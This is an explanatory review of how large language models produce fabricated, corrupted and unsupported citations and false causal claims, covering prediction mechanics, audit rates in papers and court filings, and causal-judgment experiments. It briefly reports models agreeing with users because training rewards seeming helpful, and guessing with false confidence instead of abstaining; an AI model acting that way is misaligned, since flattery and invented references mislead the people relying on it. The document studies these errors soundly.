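# False citations and false causal claims in large language models: whether the errors are systematic, and how they are explained

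## How language models produce citations and causal claims, and what makes an error systematic

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Much of this text is true, but some of it presents plausible falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucinations include references to publications that do not exist and claims that one thing caused another when the evidence shows no such link. The model writes both as fluently as the true statements around them.

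In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three chatbots, in May 2025, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web. Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001 with a thesis called "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three got the title and year wrong and only ChatGPT named the right university, but all three titles were in roughly the right field.

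OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, describes a single chatbot that gave three different wrong titles. This differs from three models each giving a different wrong title, because any one of those models might repeat its error consistently, while the single chatbot's errors were inconsistent.

### From predicted text to a reference

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks; Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, put the English token at about three quarters of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

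p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose, using invented figures, that after the text "Kalai completed his dissertation in", a model gives a probability of 30% to 2001, the correct year, 25% to 2002 and 45% to other years. If the program draws a year according to these probabilities, it will be wrong 70% of the time, using the same procedure that produces the right answer. Once "2002" is in the text, the model generates the rest of the text to fit that year. A setting called temperature controls how the program draws each token. At low temperature it nearly always picks the most probable token, and at high temperature it picks less probable ones more often.

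The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. They minimise the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model assigns to a training text x. Using natural logarithms, the penalty for a single token is 1.20 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 30%, and 0.11 if it gave it 90%. As OpenAI points out, nothing in this procedure marks a statement as true or false; the training text supplies only examples of fluent writing.

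Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and rewards. It changes which continuations the model is likely to produce, including how often it abstains, for example by writing "I don't know", instead of guessing, but it does not give the model a catalogue of publications to consult. It can also have side effects, such as a tendency to agree with the user, which Sharpton and colleagues trace to training that rewards answers for seeming helpful.

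Parametric memory is what a model can state from its weights alone. The weights hold no list of records, so the model has to rebuild a title token by token each time someone asks for it. In retrieval, a search tool finds documents and the program places them in the text that the model is continuing, so the model can copy a reference from them. Most assistants now come with such a tool, but they can still draw on parametric memory.

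Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic records of 931 papers, with search switched on. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the training data, than for much-cited papers. How well known a paper is should not matter if the models relied only on search, and the two researchers conclude that the models lean heavily on memory even when they can search. Some of the drop probably has another cause, because GPT-5's accuracy on papers about artificial intelligence fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, although its stated knowledge ends in October 2024, before either group. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute that difference to search engines having indexed less of the newest work.

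### Three kinds of false citation

A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets its authors, title, year, venue or identifier wrong. An unsupported citation gives the details of a real work correctly but cites it for a claim it does not contain.

The examples below and the article they are based on are invented. Suppose Orlov and Reyes published "Night Shifts and Word Recall in Nurses" in the *Journal of Occupational Memory* in 2014, and reported that nurses recalled fewer words after a night shift than after a day shift.

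| Kind | Invented example | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Orlov, "Shift Work and Lifelong Memory Loss", *Journal of Occupational Memory*, 2017 | No such article exists |
| Corrupted | Orlov and Reyes, "Night Shifts and Word Recall in Nurses", *Sleep and Labour*, 2011 | The article exists; the journal and year are wrong |
| Unsupported | A correct reference to the 2014 article, attached to the claim that night work causes dementia | The article measured word recall and did not study dementia |

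Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, make the same distinctions in a study of chatbots that answer medical questions using search. Of 7,676 citations they could match to a real study, 232 had errors in details such as the year or the lead author. Another 23 citations led to no publication. The researchers did not count unsupported citations, so their figures do not give an upper limit on how many references would have misled a reader.

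The line between fabricated and corrupted citations is less sharp in practice than the definitions above suggest. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, classes any citation with errors in two or more fields as a severe form of fabrication. Under the definitions above, such a citation is corrupted as long as a reader can trace it to a real work. Not every corrupted citation comes from a language model. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-examination of references in survey papers on artificial intelligence, lists 41 real works with faulty identifiers. Two of these had identifiers that appear on the publisher's own site but were never registered. Elsewhere in the same material, a reference credited a feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. The name resembles that of the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, and the most likely source of the error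 is software that collects bibliographic data automatically.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsupported citations into nine categories, including a last one for errors that don't fit the others. A careful reader can spot some of these errors easily, as when 30% of participants in the source reported side effects but the citing sentence gives 50%. Spotting others requires understanding the source, as when a finding about Twitter is cited as a finding about all social media, or when the source supports half of a sentence and doesn't address the rest. People make these errors too. The paper cites a 2015 review of the medical literature by Jergas, which put the share of quotations with some error at 25.4%.

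The existence of a cited work is therefore weak evidence that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on open questions in biomedicine, checks existence and support separately. Of 3,342 citations by DeepSeek-V4 that led to real papers, and so would pass a check for existence alone, 41.2% fully supported the claim beside them, 45.8% partly supported it, and 13.1% did not support it. These shares are uncertain because another language model judged support from titles and abstracts only, and a second judging model put the unsupported share at 7.6%.

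### False causes

A causal attribution states that one event or factor brought about another. A model produces it the same way it produces a reference, by continuing the text, and can write "because" as easily as "and then". Both halves of the claim may be true while the link between them is false, which makes the error hard to check. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that each field of a reference has one correct value in a publisher's database. There is no comparable database for checking causal claims.

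One common mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause. Districts with more pharmacies may also have more deaths, but closing the pharmacies would not prevent deaths if both numbers are higher only because more elderly people live there. A similar mistake is to assume that one event caused another because it came first. Someone takes a remedy on the fourth day of a cold, feels well on the seventh and credits the remedy, although the cold would have ended by then anyway. A writer can also reverse cause and effect, noticing that cities with more crime employ more police officers and concluding that the officers cause the crime. Or a writer may credit the wrong one of several possible causes. If a farmer changes both seed and irrigation and the harvest grows, a writer summarizing the result may credit the seed, even though plots with the new seed and the old irrigation did no better than before.

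The same sentence can contain both a false citation and a false causal claim. Suppose an observational study reports that coffee drinkers live longer, and a chatbot cites it as evidence that coffee lengthens life. Even if every bibliographic detail is correct, the study does not support the claim, which treats a correlation as a cause.

### Systematic and random error

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that publishes the field's standard vocabulary, defines random error as the component of error that "varies in an unpredictable manner" across repeated measurements. Systematic error is the total error minus this random component.

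Suppose someone asks two models ten times each for the year of a thesis completed in 2001, and gets these invented answers:

| | Ten answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1996, 2008, 1999, 2003, 2005, 1994, 2002, 1998, 2007, 1998 | 0 years |
| Model B | 2004, 2004, 2004, 2003, 2004, 2004, 2005, 2004, 2004, 2004 | 3 years too late |

All twenty answers are wrong. Model A's errors cancel out, so averaging its answers would give the correct year, while the average of Model B's answers would still be three years off. For numerical answers, the mean squared error is exactly the square of the bias (the average error) plus the variance (how widely the answers spread around their own average). This is 0 + 20.2 = 20.2 for Model A and 9 + 0.2 = 9.2 for Model B. Model B has the lower error by this measure, but almost all of its error is systematic.

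Titles and causes can't be averaged, so the distinction between bias and variance has to be adapted. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) do this for multiple-choice questions by treating a model's tendency to settle on one particular wrong option as bias, and its tendency to jump between options as variance. They report the share of total error that is due to variance, which is easy to misread without the error rate. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine but scores as maximally incoherent, because its few errors are all counted as variance.

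Language models make both scattered and systematic errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. When they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The correct count is 1, so although the answers varied, they were all too high. In the forecasts of scientific events analysed in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the models' dates were also systematically late, by a median of four months for LLaMA 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o.

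The difference matters when trying to catch errors by asking a model the same question more than once. Several detection methods compare a model's repeated answers and flag those that disagree, but Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) note in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that these methods miss errors a model makes consistently. Repeated samples can even differ in their reasoning and still share a wrong answer, according to *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026). Repetition can also make an error look more settled than it is. If a model assigns a 12% probability to one wrong title and 11% to another, the first will appear nearly every time at the lowest temperature.

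Across many questions, a model's errors can be systematic in their rate but random in their content. Suppose a model is asked for the titles of 100 famous dissertations and 100 obscure ones, three times each. It gets 4, 5 and 4 of the famous titles wrong, and 81, 79 and 80 of the obscure ones, but hardly any false title appears twice. Someone who knows that a dissertation is obscure can predict that the model will probably give a false title, but not which one. The reverse is also possible. A model might misdate only one dissertation in a hundred, but always by giving the year in which the author's supervisor graduated.

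The content of false citations can also be partly predictable. The three false titles for Kalai's dissertation all suited a researcher in machine learning, presumably because his name narrowed the possibilities. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked newer chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, a question that narrows the possibilities very little, and the wrong answers ranged from a statistical term to an investment fund to a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Calling false citations systematic therefore leaves open whether one can predict their rate, their direction or their wording. A finding that false citations are more common for obscure works shows only that their rate is predictable.

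Researchers have proposed four explanations for such errors. The first is that some facts are rare in the training text. If a fact appears once or never, the model has no pattern from which to predict it, a point that Kalai and colleagues develop into a mathematical theory. The second is that tests and training reward guessing, because they give credit for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". The third is that the processes inside the model that should recognize whether a matter is familiar sometimes fail, so it answers when it should abstain. The fourth is that the model imitates human writing, including the look of a reference, the mistakes people repeat and their readiness to claim causes.

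## How often models write false citations, and where

Some researchers measure false citations by asking a model for references and looking each one up. They have found that anywhere from a few per cent to more than 90% of the references are false. Others check the reference lists of published papers, where authors, editors and reviewers have already had a chance to remove mistakes, and mostly find rates below 1%.

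### Asking models for references

The early tests relied on searching by hand. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, write short essays on 42 topics typical of first-year courses at American universities. They asked for at least five scholarly sources per essay and searched catalogues, databases and publishers' sites for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained errors such as a wrong year or page number. GPT-4's fabrication rate was highest for book chapters, at 70% of the 23 it cited, compared with 18% for articles and 8% for books.

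Later tests are much larger, and software does most of the checking. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 fields of computer science. Between 14.23% and 94.93% were false, depending on the model. The researchers' program searches for each title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and counts a citation as false unless it finds a title more than 90% similar. In a long title, that allows a difference of one or two words. The program therefore rejects citations of real papers if the model garbled the title, and accepts correct titles with invented authors. The threshold rarely rejects genuine references, since only 0.4% of those in published papers scored 90% or lower, compared with 50.3% of those the models wrote.

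The threshold for matching a reference to a real work can greatly change the measured error rate. In another audit, a researcher asked ten commercial models, without search, for papers on 101 topics in four academic fields, and compared the 69,557 references they gave with three scholarly databases. The audit covered small and mid-range models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and excluded the largest models and those specialized in reasoning. At the strict threshold, 41.7% of all the references were classed as false, and the rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At a looser threshold, the overall rate fell to 17.4%, and the models' rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. More than half of the references classed as false at the strict threshold therefore resembled a real work closely enough to pass the looser one, and many of them are probably corrupted rather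 than fabricated. How many is unclear, because a separate automated check recovered real works for only about 10% of the references classed as false.

At the strict threshold, the rate also varied by field: 26.6% for artificial intelligence and language processing, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. The researcher suggests that the rate is lower in fields where more of the literature is freely available online, and so likely to be in the training text. Structural engineers, for example, publish mostly in subscription journals.

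The same audit compared two prompts, one asking for the most important and influential papers on a topic and the other for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models gave a higher share of false references for recent advances. The published rates are 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for influential work. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, which covers all 69,557 references, so the rates for the two prompts must come from a narrower set or a different way of counting. They may count each distinct title once, which would raise the false share because real papers recur across answers more often than false ones do.

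The statistical test reported beside those two rates offers a way to estimate the gap for the full set. For a comparison of two groups, the number of observations equals the test statistic divided by the square of the effect size:

917.6 ÷ 0.115² ≈ 69,400

This is almost exactly the full set of references. If the two prompts produced similar numbers of references, an effect of 0.115 means a gap of about 11 percentage points, but the published rates differ by 19 points. The evidence that models do worse on recent work is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much worse they do.

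The researcher also ran a control in which the models were told to explain each topic without citing any papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and the researcher concludes that false citations arise only when a user asks for citations. The control cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only that the models followed the instruction. It did not test how often they would cite something without being asked.

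Some other evidence suggests that the errors depend on what the prompt asks for. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* examined 36 academic-style documents generated by four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Documents written under stricter citation requirements contained more invalid references. When the prompt had no such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims in the text. Thirty-six documents are too few to estimate precise rates, but the result suggests that users who stop asking for references may get errors that are harder to check.

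### Familiar and obscure topics

A comparison between whole academic fields combines the effects of many differences, including how well databases cover each field. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, avoided some of this by studying only mental health. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write a general and a specialized literature review on each of three disorders, and checked all 176 references by hand.

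| Disorder | Fabricated references | Error-free references, among those to real works |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Depression is the best known and most researched of the three disorders, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, is the least known and researched. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure in the table as 59%, but the detailed results add up to 10 of 34, or 29%.) Narrowing the topic had no consistent effect. GPT-4o fabricated more references in the specialized review of binge eating disorder than in the general one (46% against 17%), but fewer in the specialized review of body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%).

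Each row of the table is based on only two documents, and references within a document are not independent, so a second run could give noticeably different percentages. But the contrast between depression and the other two disorders is large, and it agrees with the variation between fields in the bigger audit. Linardon's team also found that a working link is poor evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o gave DOIs (permanent codes for locating publications online) for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of the DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

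Fabrication rates vary widely in more recent medical tests. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the default version of ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.13%) when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports rates of 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok in neurocritical care, a small specialty that treats life-threatening illness of the brain and nerves. The higher rates in the smaller specialty would fit the idea that models fabricate more citations on obscure topics, but the two tests used different models and prompts, so the comparison alone is weak evidence for it.

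### False references in published papers

Audits of conference papers show that false references rose sharply after chatbots became common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match, and the researchers checked these by hand. They found at least one false reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and in 275 papers from 2025 (2.59%). In 199 of these 295 papers, the software had flagged only one or two references, so a reviewer who sampled a few would probably have missed them.

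Smaller audits found the same trend. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, found no untraceable titles in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 false references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts include both fabricated and corrupted citations. One computing education example has a real title and the correct conference, but every author is wrong.

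Untraceable references existed before chatbots, however. Xu and colleagues also checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security, and confirmed by hand that 604 contained an invalid citation. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models therefore don't account for every untraceable reference in 2025.

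The best-known audit of medical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. About one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated citations among the about 97.1 million it could verify because they had a DOI or a PubMed number.

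That is only about 4 in every 100,000 references. The check probably missed many fabrications, because it covered only references with an identifier, and an invented work has no identifier of its own. According to Practical Neurology, the team acknowledged two further limits. They estimated how many of the flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed, and they could not determine whether the cause was AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

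### Estimating the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to estimate the total number of false references without deciding whether any particular one is false. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025, searched for each cited title in two large bibliographic databases, and found matches for 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove non-academic items, such as news articles, and to correct titles that their software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar found some of these, and the rest formed the pool of unmatched references.

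Many unmatched references have nothing to do with AI. Some are real works that the databases lack, and others have formatting that defeats the software. But such failures were roughly as common in late 2022 as in 2020, so the researchers treat the rate before chatbots as a baseline and subtract it:

excess at time t = unmatched rate at time t − baseline rate

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of every 100,000 references went unmatched before chatbots and 1,300 do now. The method would estimate that 300 false references are due to language models, but it cannot show which of the 1,300 they are. The other 1,000 are ordinary failures, so anyone who picked one of the 1,300 at random and accused its author of using a chatbot carelessly would be wrong about 77% of the time.

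The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN host preprints, which are papers that authors post before journal review. PubMed Central holds mainly articles from peer-reviewed journals, and the researchers checked a 10% random sample of its recent papers.

| Archive | Main subjects | Papers checked | Estimated false share of references | Estimated false references that month |
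|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The four monthly figures add up to 12,738. Zhao's team estimate that there were 146,932 false references in all of 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team evidently had to scale up from the sample, and the last four months of the year are a projection.

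The estimate would be too high if some other change had made references harder to match after 2022. For instance, databases take time to index new publications, and a paper from 2025 is likely to cite newer works than one from 2021, although the Google Scholar search should catch many of these. The estimate could also be too low, because the method checks only titles and so counts a real title with the wrong authors as correct. The researchers also accept a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so a fabricated work can pass once enough authors have copied the citation. They consider 146,932 a lower bound.

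The link to language models is circumstantial but fairly strong. The excess appears after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and grows fastest from mid-2024. Across arXiv subfields, it correlates with an estimate of AI use based on the wording of abstracts (r = 0.441), though this leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained. The excess is also larger in papers whose abstracts look more AI-written. The false references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern is more consistent with many authors accepting a few chatbot suggestions without checking them than with a few authors submitting wholly invented bibliographies.

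Papers with false references tended to have last authors with shorter publication records. Before 2023, these last authors had published 62.1% fewer papers on arXiv and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central than authors of similar papers from the same time and field. Small teams also had higher rates of false references than large ones. Newcomers may use chatbots more, or may know the literature less well and so fail to notice a made-up title. The comparison cannot separate these reasons.

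### Who gets the credit

False references often name real people. To study whom they name, Zhao and colleagues had to deal again with the fact that nobody knows which unmatched references are false. They gave every unmatched reference two probabilities that add up to 1: p, that a language model invented it, and q, that it is an ordinary failure to match. Both depend on the date, so an unmatched reference from 2021 has a p near zero, and one from 2025 has a higher p. For references that do match, both are zero. The researchers then fitted the equation

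y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the characteristic of interest, such as how many papers the cited author has published. The terms γ and δ adjust for the field and the date, α is a constant and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficients β and θ estimate how much false references and ordinary failures, respectively, differ from genuine references in y.

On arXiv, authors named in false references were 22.2% less likely than those in genuine ones to match any existing researcher, so some of the names are invented. Those who did match were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable genuine references. The share with male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher, a difference the researchers describe as suggestive. False references also listed fewer authors and were less likely to put the most senior author last, as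 is the custom in many sciences.

The matching method might explain part of the skew towards prolific authors. To avoid confusing people who share a name, the researchers accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the author's earlier work, which is more likely for someone with hundreds of papers. But the genuine references in the same papers also skew towards prominent authors, compared with the reference lists of similar papers. This suggests that chatbots disproportionately recommend work by well-known researchers even when the work exists.

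The audit of ten commercial models also found a bias toward highly cited papers. The median citation count of the real papers each model cited ranged from 359 to 1,132, whereas the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100 citations. This comparison exaggerates the bias, however, because one of the two prompts asked for the most influential papers, which are usually highly cited.

### What moderation and review let through

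arXiv moderators screen preprints before they appear, but do not systematically check their reference lists. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that, by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were false, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators evidently reject many careless papers for other reasons. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of nonexistent citations get past them, because far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected.

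Journal review removes few false references from preprints. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the false references remained. False references were markedly less common in the most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals and markedly more common in the least prestigious tenth, but their rate did not fall steadily with prestige in between. Review probably misses false references partly because few people check for them. In a survey with 94 valid responses, Xu and colleagues found that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly and 41.5% of authors copy ready-made bibliographic records without checking them.

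Published false references can spread. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work if other papers cite it, even when it has no copy of the work, and Zhao's team found a steep rise since 2024 in entries with no real publication behind them. An author who looks up a fabricated title may find it there. Sakai and colleagues warn against treating a false reference as proof that the person citing it used a chatbot, since that person may have copied it from a source that looked reliable.

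### Court filings

Lawyers have also relied on court decisions that models invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers submitted at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they produced purported copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic profile of such errors.

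Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a running list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Robert also reports that new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and that Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Better checking before filing would also lower the count, even if models made as many errors as before. The list covers only the cases courts noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so it can't be used to calculate how often such filings contain false citations.

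### What an explanation has to account for

False citations are more common for obscure disorders and thinly documented fields, which suggests that the training text matters, as the explanation from rare facts would predict. They are also more common for recent work, but this fits the explanation less well, because a recent paper may be absent from the training text rather than just rare in it. A model would then need to detect that it has no information about the paper.

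Models given identical prompts differed fivefold in their rates of false citations at the strict threshold, and differences in knowledge may not fully explain this. The two models with the lowest rates, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, also gave about half as many references as most of the others. Perhaps they left out low-confidence references, in which case the rates would depend partly on how readily a model guesses.

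An explanation also has to account for what the false references look like. They understate the size of research teams, tend to use prominent names and often have titles that resemble real ones. They also appear alongside correct references in the same list.

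## How models misjudge causes

Researchers cannot check causal claims against a database, so they often test models' causal judgment with evidence they have constructed themselves, because they then know which conclusions it supports. They have also studied how models handle real material, such as scientific articles, news and logs of failed computer tasks.

### A treatment that makes no difference

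Psychologists devised the contingency judgment task to study how people learn about causes. A participant sees a series of cases, each showing whether a possible cause was present and whether an outcome followed, and then rates how effective the cause is. Suppose the cases are 100 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Untreated | 15 | 5 | 75% |

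The contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

ΔP = P(recovery | treatment) − P(recovery | no treatment) = 60/80 − 15/20 = 0

Treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate, so the data provide no evidence that the treatment works. But 60 of the 100 patients took it and recovered, by far the largest group, and someone who thinks mainly of them will believe that it works. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality. The data don't prove that the treatment is useless either, since with only 20 untreated patients a real effect of ten percentage points could easily go unseen.

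In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave this task to three models from 2024. They generated 1,000 scenarios with a contingency of zero, each listing 20 to 100 patients. Some scenarios concerned invented treatments, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn disorder", or unnamed ones, such as "Medicine Y". Others concerned alternative medicine or established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. The models had to answer with a single number and no explanation, on a scale from 0 (not effective) through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 (totally effective). Carro's team counted 0 as the correct answer.

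| Model | Mean rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

All three models rated useless treatments as having some effect. Familiarity with real drugs does not explain this, because they rated invented and unnamed treatments no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher.

The size of the illusion is less certain. The correct answer is 0, the bottom of the scale, so every mistake raises the average, and a model answering at random would average about 50. Only GPT-4o-Mini, which never gave 0 and whose ratings clustered around 75, did clearly worse than that. Claude's median rating was exactly 50. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", but a model may still use the middle of a scale to express doubt. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values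 and that their study had no human participants for comparison.

The experiment also included no scenarios in which the treatment worked, so it cannot distinguish a model that ignores the evidence from one that uses it but overrates useless treatments. The first might rate both useless and effective treatments at 75, while the second might rate useless ones at 40 and effective ones at 95.

The researchers conclude that their results support the view that models repeat causal language without understanding causality. A simpler possibility is that the models miscounted, because they had to sort up to 100 patients into four groups and compare two fractions without writing down any working. They may also have taken a shortcut, such as reporting the recovery rate among treated patients, which would give 75 in the example above. As a next step, Carro's team suggest letting the models show their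 working, which would help to separate these explanations.

The evidence that the result holds at different temperatures is also weaker than it looks. For all three models, the published means, medians and standard deviations for ten runs at temperature 1 match those for a single run at temperature 0 to two decimal places. This is very unlikely to be chance, so one set was probably copied by mistake. A third set, from runs at each model's default temperature, differs slightly but shows the same ranking.

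### Two causes of one effect

In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) give a more favorable picture. They tested more than 20 models on questions that 48 American students had answered in an earlier experiment. Each question describes a situation involving the economy, the weather or society, in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. The student or model sees some of the facts and estimates the probability of another, from 0 to 100.

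Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet, rain is a likely reason, but it becomes less likely once someone learns that the sprinkler was on. This drop is called explaining away. If nobody has looked at the lawn, however, news about the sprinkler should not change the estimate for rain, because the two are independent. Changing it anyway is called a Markov violation. The researchers measured both:

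explaining away = P(rain | wet, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet, sprinkler on)

Markov violation = | P(rain | sprinkler on) − P(rain | sprinkler off) |

The students showed little explaining away, about 0.1, and they made Markov violations by letting one cause affect their estimate of the other. Most models showed much more explaining away and almost no Markov violations. A minority of the models made the same Markov violations as the students.

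More explaining away is not necessarily better. The stories don't state how common or how powerful each cause is, so there is no single correct probability. To see what each participant seemed to assume, the researchers fitted the answers to a standard formula:

P(effect | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ each equal 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths of the two causes are m₁ and m₂, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The following table uses invented values, including a 50% chance of rain before anyone looks at the lawn.

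| Assumptions | Chance of rain if wet, sprinkler off | Chance of rain if wet, sprinkler on | Explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong causes, few others (m = 0.8, b = 0.1) | 89% | 54% | 0.35 |
| Weaker causes, many others (m = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 60% | 54% | 0.06 |

Someone who thinks that lawns often get wet for other reasons should therefore show little explaining away. The students' answers fit this description, since they implied weaker causes and more outside influences than most of the models' did. Dettki and colleagues call the models more rule-based because the models treat the stated causes as nearly the only ones. That works better in a puzzle than in a hospital, where unmentioned causes are common. Markov violations are a clearer mistake, because the stories present the two causes as independent.

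The researchers also varied the prompts. Some prompts replaced meaningful names, such as "interest rates", with random strings, and others added irrelevant text, either filler Latin or sentences from one of the other stories. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and led to more Markov violations, though still fewer than among the students, who had seen no such text.

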